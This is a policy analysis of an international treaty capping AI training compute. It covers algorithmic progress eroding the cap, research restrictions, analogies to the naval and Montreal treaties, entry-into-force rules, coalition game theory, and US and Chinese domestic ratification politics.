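Developers keep reaching the same capability with less training compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although much of it comes from better data. If the compute required falls by a factor *g* each year, a fixed cap permits *gⁿ* times as much effective training after *n* years. The cap weakens 100-fold in ln 100 ÷ ln *g* years, which is 4.2 years if *g* is 3 and 2.6 years if *g* is 6. After a 100-fold weakening, a model trained at the MIRI cap would match one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

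The threefold figure, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The sixfold figure is the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. They model capability as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute and *b* stands for the quality of algorithms and data. They find *k* by comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. They then attribute the rest of the improvement over time to *b*. With *k* = 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

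The value for *k* rests on only three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The LLaMA 2 family alone would give a fourfold yearly improvement, and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one. The full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement.

The same study gives a rough idea of what a freeze on training compute would achieve. The best models have gained about 0.55 points a year on its scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If training compute were held constant and research continued as before, progress in algorithms and data would still add about 0.3 points a year, so overall progress would slow by a little less than half. This estimate is also very uncertain, since the remaining gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

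Newer estimates still differ widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found yearly improvements of 16- to 60-fold among models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the data were averaged. It forecasts about 20-fold for the following year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, who led the sixfold study, gave a best guess of tenfold but said his answer might change from day to day. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates 3.2-fold from the falling price of running openly available models, after removing the effect of better hardware, but this is only indirect evidence about training.

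| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Range | Time until a cap weakens 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 2.6 years (1.2 years to never) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) | 1.5 years (0.9 to 6.6) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) | 2 years (1.2 to 6.6) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, October 2026 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90% interval) | 3.9 years (2.4 to 10.7) |

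The highest estimates are for catching up, where a developer matches a capability another model already has. This can be much easier than advancing the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the smaller model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Under a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would mostly be catching up with existing models, so the cap would probably weaken at the faster rates. Progress beyond those models would be slower.

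Even the catch-up figures may be too high. Online commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* debated whether a few models that used unusually large amounts of compute, such as Grok, had inflated the result. One commenter pointed out that capability levels without those models still showed improvements of 16- to 26-fold a year.

A cap would work better if many algorithmic improvements pay off only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that most of the gains it measured came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, which today's language models use. These gains grew with scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold over a decade, less than hardware improved. If that pattern holds, much of the measured progress came from making runs bigger, and a cap would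 also slow algorithmic progress.

A negotiator shouldn't count on this. The result is extrapolated from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger, and it leaves out gains from data and post-training. Epoch AI notes that AI improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which suggests that progress can continue under a cap.

Better algorithms also make small clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues point out that, to keep the same assurance, the largest permitted unmonitored cluster would have to shrink as fast as algorithms improve. A limit of 16 chips would fall to a single chip in two and a half years if algorithms improved threefold each year, and in about 18 months if they improved sixfold. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips, so a treaty could lower its thresholds on a schedule only for a while.

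### Restricting the research itself

Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A treaty body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or allowed under supervision. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research for particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted unless it also advanced general capabilities.

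People are the only thing inspectors could readily count here. The published contributor lists for six leading models contain 2,708 names, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers. Perhaps a few hundred of them are critical. A government would struggle to recruit many of these people into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

But a few people can come up with an important idea. The transformer alone reduced the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, according to a study that Scher and colleagues cite. Rival governments could also easily disagree about what Article VIII covers, since it applies to work that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". A state could describe general research as medical research or move it into a classified laboratory.

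AI systems that do research are an even bigger problem. Barnett expects them to make restrictions on human researchers far less effective, and Amodei says they are already doing so­me research. Inspectors would then have to check what existing models are doing, which is harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

Barnett nevertheless thinks that governments would need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic for a cap with a large safety margin. A 100-fold margin would last about two years by Epoch AI's best guess, even with no restrictions on research. Two countries could reasonably leave research out of the agreement if they wanted only a short slowdown, but not if they wanted to wait decades, as the MIRI draft allows.

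### Lessons from warships and ozone

The Washington Naval Treaty shows what happens when a limit covers only part of a competition. It measured ships by displacement, which equals a ship's weight. The treaty limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and set a maximum total tonnage for each navy's battleships. The powers exchanged inventories of their largest ships and had to scrap dozens that the treaty listed by name.

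The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship than a battleship, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit the total. Navies responded by competing to build cruisers close to that maximum. The United States, Britain and Japan did not agree on cruiser totals until the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A compute cap on each training run would encourage the same response, because developers could train many models just below it. The approval rule in the MIRI draft partly addresses this, since inspectors can refuse a run. An agreement without such a rule would need to limit each country's total training compute.

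The Montreal Protocol had a different problem, because the chemicals it limits damage the ozone layer to different degrees. The negotiators gave each one a weight, called its ozone-depletion potential. CFC-11, once common in refrigeration and foam, has a weight of 1. CFC-115 has a weight of 0.6, and halon-1301, used in fire extinguishers, has a weight of 10. Governments multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its weight, add up the results for each group of chemicals, and compare the total with that group's limit. Under the original limits, a country that gave up six tonnes of CFC-11 could make ten tonnes of CFC-115, so it could keep the uses it valued most without increasing the total damage.

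Even these weights counted only damage to the ozone layer. Many companies replaced the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties added limits on hydrofluorocarbons and weighted each one by its effect on the climate.

An AI agreement could weight compute in a similar way. If a new technique halved the compute needed for a given capability, each FLOP used with the technique would count twice. The MIRI draft contains a crude version of this, since its limit for modifying an old model is a tenth of its limit for training a new one.

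Finer weights would be much harder to agree on than the weights for ozone-depleting chemicals. Chemists can measure a molecule's fixed behavior, but the benefit of a training technique changes with the size of the run. In experiments described by Epoch AI, switching to a modern transformer cut the compute needed about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Inspectors who measured a new technique in small, cheap runs could therefore badly underestimate its benefit in a large one.

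## Choosing the founding members and the entry-into-force rule

Negotiators have to decide which states must join the agreement at the start and which can join later. They also need an entry-into-force rule, which sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify the treaty (formally accept it) before it binds anyone.

### Where the chips and developers are

The United States has far more AI compute than any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and 18% to all other countries. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some of their data centres are abroad, but the US government can regulate the companies, so US membership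 would cover more than the compute on US territory.

China's share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. American export rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres, and Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude these chips. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in a third country, so either China would have to take responsibility for its companies' training abroad or the host country would have to join the agreement.

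China is unlikely to close the gap with its own chips soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip maker, to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

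Chinese models are much closer to American ones than this difference in chips would suggest. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (range four to fourteen). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could reach nine months. A US government testing centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder, however, notes that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap and that the centre probably has a political agenda.

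The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) suggests a smaller gap. It cites Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese model scored only 3% below the best American one on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15% earlier in the year. But a percentage on one benchmark doesn't translate into months. When the best models already answer most questions correctly, a large difference in ability can show up as a few points. Seven months remains the best estimate of the gap, and it makes China the one country that could quickly overtake the United States if the Americans alone stopped.

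Neither country makes leading AI chips alone, so the table also includes the other places that production depends on. The figures for South Korea and Japan come from *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), an anonymous market analysis, so they are less reliable than the rest.

| State or territory | What it has | What could happen if it stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% of AI compute; every frontier model since 2023 | The leader would carry on |
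| China | About 10% of AI compute; the next-best models | It would overtake a paused United States within months |
| Taiwan | Factories that make almost every leading AI chip | It could supply non-parties |
| Netherlands | The only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | It could equip new factories in non-parties |
| South Korea | About 88% of the market for high-bandwidth memory | It could relieve Huawei's main shortage |
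| Japan | Over 90% of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print chips | It could supply new factories in non-parties |

Taiwan would be difficult to include as a founding member because China claims the island and would not sign a treaty beside it as a fellow state. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected Taiwan's nuclear facilities for decades under an arrangement that involves the United States, although Taiwan belongs to neither the agency nor the UN. Inspectors could enter Taiwanese chip factories on similar terms if Beijing tolerated the American role.

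Countries that chips pass through matter too. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with large-scale smuggling.

### Why self-enforcing coalitions tend to be small

No world government can make a state join a treaty or keep to it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett therefore studied self-enforcing agreements, in which no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He used two mathematical models to show that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

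A simple version of his argument needs only two numbers. Suppose ten states can each restrain themselves at a cost of 10, and each state's restraint gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 3. A state that acts alone loses 7. If all ten act, each gains 20. When *k* states have joined, the payoffs are:

member = 3*k* − 10

outsider = 3*k*

With four members, each member gains 2, and none has a reason to leave. If one did, the other three would each get 9 − 10 = −1, so they would give up too and the state that left would end with nothing. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 as an outsider and would get only 5 as a member. The coalition therefore stops at four, and the ten states together gain 80 out of a possible 200.

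If one of the four states left, the other three would be better off giving up the agreement, so the threat of collapse is credible and keeps all four in. In a coalition of five, the threat would not be credible, because the remaining four would still gain from continuing. In general, the stable coalition is the smallest one whose members don't lose by belonging to it.

Suppose each state's restraint gives every state a benefit of 6 instead of 3. A coalition of two is then stable, and a third state would lose 4 by joining. The total gain rises to 100, but the possible gain rises to 500, so the states obtain a fifth of it, down from two-fifths. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest when the gains from it are largest. Deterring free riders then requires heavy penalties, which also hurt the states that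 impose them, so the threat to impose them is hard to believe.

He is more optimistic about agreements between two states. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, they can sustain full cooperation by each matching the other's restraint or cheating. With three or more states, this can break down because they are tempted to renegotiate after a violation instead of punishing it.

### Whether AI fits the model

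Barrett's example assumes that each state's restraint helps by the same amount and costs the same. Neither assumption fits AI. For instance, American companies have much more revenue at stake. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together have about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The more important difference is in the benefits. A country that cuts its pollution makes the air a little cleaner whatever the others do, but if one holdout can train an AI system that endangers everyone, restraint by all the others only postpones the danger. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might delay it by only about six months. Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on what people do with the time.

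It also depends on how dangerous each government thinks training is. Suppose that by training alone a state gains an advantage worth 10 and costs its rival 10. A disaster would cost each of them 100, and if either or both train, its probability is *q*. The payoffs to the United States, say, would be:

| | China restrains | China trains |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0 | −10 − 100*q* |
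| **United States trains** | 10 − 100*q* | −100*q* |

If *q* is below 10%, the United States does better by training no matter what China does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides that each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If *q* is above 10%, the United States does better by holding back as long as China does too. But if China trains, the United States still does better by training, because the danger exists either way and holding back would also leave it behind. Above 10%, then, each side wants to stop only if it is confident that the other will.

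How governments can keep a limit on training depends heavily on how large each believes the risk to be. In a hypothetical case, two governments that both put the risk at 20% could keep the limit mainly by reassuring each other. If one of them put it at 2%, it would want to cheat, and the other would have to rely on inspection and penalties.

Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate a limit would see AI roughly as governments saw nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. States that shared such fears later accepted IAEA inspections. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen, where he weighed safety against trillions of dollars of value, don't suggest he is as frightened.

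The number of states capable of dangerous training also matters, arguably more than the number of signatories. If every capable state has to comply and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all of them comply is 81% with two states and 35% with ten. Founders should therefore try to keep the capable group small. This is the best argument for bringing in the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan early. None of them trains frontier models, but their exports will largely determine how many other countries can.

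### Rules for entry into force

A government that fears being the only one to stop can ratify safely if the treaty binds nobody until enough others have joined. The treaty may take effect without a state that matters if its entry-into-force rule requires too little, or never take effect if the rule requires too much.

| Treaty | Ratifications required | Time from opening for signature to entry into force |
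|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Eleven, covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | 15 months |
| NPT | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 others | 20 months |
| CWC | Any 65 states | 4 years and 3 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |

*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) could enter into force only after ratification by a minimum number of states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. This rule required most of the large consumers to join but did not name any of them. Only a country with more than a third of world consumption could have blocked the protocol alone. States that joined later immediately had to meet the obligations that already applied to the founders, so they could not gain extra years of production by waiting. But developing countries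 with low consumption could delay for ten years.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. Its negotiators listed 44 states that had nuclear power or research reactors and required all of them to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. India objected that its inclusion put pressure on it to join a treaty it had rejected. At the end of 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed without ratifying, and Russia had just withdrawn its ratification.

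With a list like this, any one holdout can keep the treaty from taking effect, and each can cite the others as a reason not to ratify. The members have still built most of the treaty's monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. Members of an AI treaty could likewise start registering chips and training inspectors before it took effect.

The Montreal formula would fail if negotiators copied it for AI. The United States has 72% of the compute, so it would exceed a two-thirds threshold by itself, and the limit could take effect without China. A threshold high enough to require China would also work poorly. It would have to be above 90%, roughly the combined share of all other countries, and a few medium-sized holdouts could then jointly block the treaty.

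The NPT rule is a better model. It named the three states without which the treaty would have been pointless and required a number of others without saying which. An AI agreement could name the United States and China and require parties that together hold 90% of AI compute. The two powers have 82%, so states with 8 of the remaining 18 percentage points would have to join, but probably none of them could block the agreement alone. Naming the two powers would add no obstacle, because neither would accept a limit without the other.

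Negotiators would also have to choose a date for counting the chips. The Montreal Protocol used the year before its signature, so no country could raise its share by producing more during the talks. But AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). At that rate, about 70% of the world's AI compute would be new a year after the count. If ratification took longer than a year, the parties would need a fresh count, or the rule might leave out a state that had since become important.

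### Two powers, a broad conference or two classes

Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The treaty itself would be open to all countries. A small council could change the rules quickly, which matters when a cap weakens every year. Barrett's point about pairs also supports this approach.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how an agreement negotiated by a few founding states can fall short. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated it among themselves and then opened it to all states. More than a hundred joined, but France continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty was still worth having because fewer tests meant less radioactive fallout. A country that stayed outside an AI agreement and continued frontier training could undo much more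 of the benefit.

A broad founding conference would give more countries a say, and so a reason to accept the result, but it would be slow. The states that negotiated the test-ban treaty worked by consensus, which let India block the text, and the treaty's supporters had to take it to the UN General Assembly. Barrett adds that when every country has to agree, each may promise very little. For AI, that could mean a training cap so high that nobody would have to change their plans.

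Finke assumes something between these two, that China and the members of NATO sign while weaker states stay out. This group, chosen for its military ties, would include the Netherlands but not Japan, South Korea or Taiwan, so it would miss much of the chip supply.

Separate but linked agreements might work better than a single one. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommends this approach for climate change, with separate agreements on individual gases. For AI, the United States and China could agree on the training limit while the supplier countries joined a linked agreement on who may buy chips and chip-making machines. A delay in Japan or the Netherlands would then not hold up the training limit.

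The NPT offers a third structure, with two classes of member. States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members had to agree never to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. An AI treaty on these lines might let the United States and China train large systems under supervision and forbid everyone else to do so.

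India has always called the NPT discriminatory because a state's rights under it depend on whether that state had tested a bomb by a certain date, and because the nuclear powers have not disarmed in more than fifty years. The objection would be stronger against a similar AI agreement. A country can prosper without nuclear weapons, but one barred from training advanced models could depend on foreign suppliers for its medicine, software and defence.

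Defenders of the NPT reply that the nuclear powers would not have signed anything else, and that the other members also benefit when their neighbours stay unarmed. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them now. The treaty is not the only reason, since American and Soviet security guarantees also discouraged allies from building bombs. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The United States had lobbied heavily for this, but the extension still suggests that most non-nuclear states preferred an unequal treaty to none.

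That defence works only if the alternative is no treaty. The MIRI draft takes a fairer option for AI by applying the same training cap to everyone, including the United States and China. The inequality is in who governs. Poorer states could still ask for payment in return for joining, and trade pressure might bring in some holdouts, but neither group would give up a right that the two powers kept.

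If Executive Council seats went to countries with large training clusters, ambitious governments would have a reason to build them. The NPT avoided this problem by setting its cut-off for nuclear-weapon states more than a year before the treaty opened for signature, so no state could qualify by testing a bomb in time. An AI treaty could instead give seats to states that help enforce the limit, such as those that control the supply of chip-making machines or memory.

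## Binding governments with different political systems

After signing an agreement on AI training, each government has to make its own companies, officials and armed forces obey it. China and the United States implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention differently. China issued its rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, sixteen months before the treaty took effect. The US Congress passed its implementing law in October 1998, eighteen months after the treaty took effect, and inspectors did not visit American chemical plants until 2000.

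### What each system makes easy and hard

An American president can sign a treaty that the Senate then rejects. Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate voted it down 51 to 48 in 1999. A new president can also revoke measures that needed no vote. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Donald Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office. A Chinese negotiator seeking a ten-year cap would have to allow for two or three more presidential elections.

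China's leaders can order compliance without winning a contested vote, but local officials don't always obey. After Beijing began a campaign against air pollution in 2013, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local firms. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Local governments value AI companies for the same reasons they valued steelworks, so China could breach an agreement with or without its leaders' knowledge, and other parties would struggle to tell whether the leaders knew.

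A one-party state can also break a treaty deliberately and keep the breach secret. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, no newspaper or opposition party could contradict it, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Democracies keep secrets too, and the US National Security Agency collected records of millions of Americans' phone calls for years before Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme to journalists in 2013. The journalists could publish the story, though, and Congress ended the programme two years later.

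### What research on political systems has found

In *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, Leeds (1999) used game theory to predict which pairs of states would cooperate. She compared the predictions with COPDAB, a database of friendly and hostile events between states up to 1978. Two democracies or two autocracies cooperated more readily than a democracy and an autocracy did.

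In one model, leaders differ in how credibly they can commit, how well they can survive a failed policy, and how easily they can change course. Democratic leaders' promises are more credible because voters can punish them for breaking their word, but voters can also punish them if the other side cheats. Autocrats can survive a failure and reverse course more easily. In an agreement between a democracy and an autocracy, the democratic leader therefore carries more of the risk.

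Autocracies differ, however, in how often they sign and keep agreements. In *Can You Trust a Dictator*, Chyzh (2014) found that most kinds do both about as often as democracies. The exception was what she calls bossism, in which one person dominates a ruling party. Bosses signed more agreements than democracies and complied with fewer of them. Their partners also signed more readily with them and complied less.

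This makes it important to know which kind of autocracy China is. In 2018 it removed the two-term limit on its presidency, and Xi has since begun a third term. If the party leadership still constrains him, Chyzh's results give little reason to expect China to comply less than a democracy would. If it doesn't, China may be easier to reach an agreement with but less likely to comply. Outsiders can't say with much confidence whether the leadership constrains him.

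In *What Drives International Cooperation?*, Tarlea and Weiler (2025) found that trade matters more than the type of autocracy. They examined 1,567 documents that members of the World Trade Organization submitted between 2000 and 2012, and counted joint statements and mutual support as cooperation. Based on the few earlier studies of how autocracies cooperate, including Mattes and Rodríguez (2014), they expected party-run states to cooperate more than other autocracies, but found hardly any difference. Democracies cooperated more than autocracies only with countries they traded with heavily, including autocracies. The United States and China trade heavily, but a government gives up far less by joining a statement on tariffs than by forgoing a possible military advantage.

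Democracies' reputation for cooperation may also rest on their behaviour in particular decades. An earlier study covering 1965 to 2000 found that moving from autocracy to democracy raised a state's predicted memberships in international organisations by 20%. Fairley, Pevehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and International Organization Membership*, extended the period to 1816–2023. Democracies joined more organisations over the whole period, but the link came from the 1940s and 1950s and from the 1970s to the 1990s, and it has generally not held since 2000.

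Democracies appear to reverse their foreign policies after elections less than recent American history suggests. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, compared foreign policies before and after changes of leader between 1918 and 2018. When a new leader drew support from different groups, democracies changed their alliances, UN votes and sanctions less than other states did. On trade, however, both kinds of state were more likely to change course. A limit on AI training would affect company revenues much as trade policy does, so the trade finding may be the better guide to whether the limit would survive a change of leader.

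All these findings apply only loosely to a limit on AI training. States in alliances and trade talks are rarely tempted to cheat in secret for a decisive advantage. States also choose what to sign, so a good record of compliance may only mean that they promised what they intended to do anyway. Agreements that limit the strength of rival great powers are too rare for reliable statistics. Most were between Washington and Moscow, and several of the most important were signed after the period covered by Leeds's data. These agreements show that a democracy and an autocracy can sign serious limits, even if Leeds's finding is right on average.

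### Legal form in Washington and Beijing

An American president can make an agreement in four ways. The vote counts below assume that 54 Democratic senators take office in January, that all of them vote in favour, and that every senator votes.

| Form | Who must approve it | Republican senators needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | 13 | New START, 2010 |
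| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, and usually 60 senators to end debate | 6 | US–Soviet interim agreement on missiles, 1972 |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | None | Accords that freed American hostages in Iran, 1981 |
| Political commitment, with no legal force | The president | None | Iran nuclear deal, 2015 |

The last two forms are quick, and for a pause of a few months speed might matter more than durability. But a president generally needs a law to control what private companies do domestically. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without one. Existing laws allow some controls on AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. But those rules control who gets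 access to a technology, while a cap would have to stop an American company from training a model for American customers.

Another obstacle is a 1961 US law that requires a treaty or new legislation before the president can commit the country to limit its armaments in a "militarily significant" way. Lawyers could dispute whether a frontier model is an armament, but a government that justified the agreement by the military danger of AI would find it awkward to argue that it is not.

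A congressional-executive agreement looks like the best choice for a limit meant to last several years. It needs fewer Republican votes in the Senate than a treaty does, and Congress could approve the agreement and set the rules for companies in the same law. Its drawback is that the House must also approve it.

In China, the State Council (the cabinet) negotiates agreements, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and other important agreements. The constitution doesn't specify whether a treaty automatically becomes domestic law, so the government usually carries treaties out through its own laws and regulations, as it did with controlled chemicals. The Standing Committee follows the party leadership, so Washington could learn little from its vote about how much support the agreement had. Officials would have the real argument earlier, inside the party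 and among the ministries, where foreigners can't follow it.

### What the November midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) reported that they would hold at least 54 Senate seats and probably more than 250 of the 435 House seats, with two Senate races still undecided. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought they might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

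But Trump can veto such legislation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so even with Hashim's higher figures, Democrats would need votes from 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Democrats will probably start by investigating the industry, according to a Washington Post report cited in International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

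Only some of the new members want stricter rules. Ten of the 17 pro-regulation candidates backed by Public First, a campaign group partly funded by Anthropic, won their races, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Its rival, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, backed 48 candidates, and 41 won, though many of them ran in safe seats. The public mood is clearer, since two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do more harm than good.

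Congress can't negotiate with China directly, but it could attach conditions to defence or other spending to push the White House into talks on AI safety, as The Standard's *Tech backlash and diplomacy* suggests. However, Democrats are also likely to push for tighter chip controls, so Beijing would face a Congress that was more supportive of limits on AI but tougher on China.

Trump could be well placed to get an agreement approved. Scholars have long argued that leaders with a hawkish reputation can more easily win support for peace at home, because voters don't suspect them of weakness. A Democratic Senate could supply most of the votes, and Trump could persuade Republicans to supply the rest. A Democratic president elected in 2028 would probably find those Republican votes harder to win. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that autocrats who face no real election have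 less need to prove their toughness, so their own wish to cooperate matters more. Washington should therefore care more about whether Xi wants a limit on AI training than about whether he could defend one at home.

Voters also passed more than 30 local measures restricting data centres. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American capacity, according to International Business Times. If local voters slow American AI anyway, China has less reason to offer anything in return for a slowdown. But the effect on training may be small, because companies could still train on the chips they already have.

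### The Iran deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to restrict its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran would cut its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,000, and would keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium. These limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

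Barack Obama made the Iran nuclear deal as a political commitment because he had no prospect of getting a treaty through a Republican Senate. In a letter in March 2015, 47 Republican senators had told Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". That September, 58 senators tried to force a vote to reject it, two short of the 60 they needed. The deal went ahead even though majorities in both houses opposed it.

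Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Leaving was easy because Congress had never repealed the main sanctions laws. Obama had only suspended the sanctions with waivers that a president had to renew every few months, and Trump stopped renewing them. Iran observed the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade, and by 2023 American officials estimated that it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in under two weeks.

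Making the Iran deal a treaty would not by itself have prevented the US from withdrawing. The Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and George W. Bush left it in 2002 without asking Congress. Donald Trump did the same with the INF Treaty in 2019. Still, those treaties lasted about three decades, while US participation in the Iran deal lasted less than three years. Legal form probably explains only some of the difference. An agreement that can win the votes of 67 senators already has supporters in both parties, and they make it harder for a later president to leave.

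Iran's concessions were also harder to reverse than those of the United States. Iran had shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, and it could rebuild only slowly. The United States had suspended sanctions and could restore them within months. China was a party to the deal and saw this happen, so its negotiators will have good reason to ask what the United States would lose by leaving an AI agreement.

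### Laws and agencies before the start date

Negotiators could require every party to pass a domestic law before the agreement takes effect. The law would set the training limit, the penalties for companies and the rights of inspectors. In the United States, this would show early whether Congress supported the agreement. It would also make exit harder. If a president left the agreement, the law would stay in force until Congress repealed it, though the president might enforce it weakly. Congress would probably want the limit to lapse if China broke the agreement, since otherwise American companies might be the only ones still bound.

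A Chinese law would be weaker evidence of commitment, because the leadership could change it or ignore it. It would still give local officials a clear order and foreign governments a text to hold Beijing to. The parties should read each other's laws before they ratify. The American law on chemical weapons let the president refuse an inspection on security grounds and banned inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. An AI law with similar exceptions could make a good treaty ineffective.

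Somebody also has to apply these laws. Asia Society describes a gap between expertise and authority in both countries. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models, but it can't license or block them, and companies work with it voluntarily. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. A June executive order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it, but the order is also voluntary and focuses mainly on hacking ability. The Energy Department has more experience handling secrets, and its nuclear weapons agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

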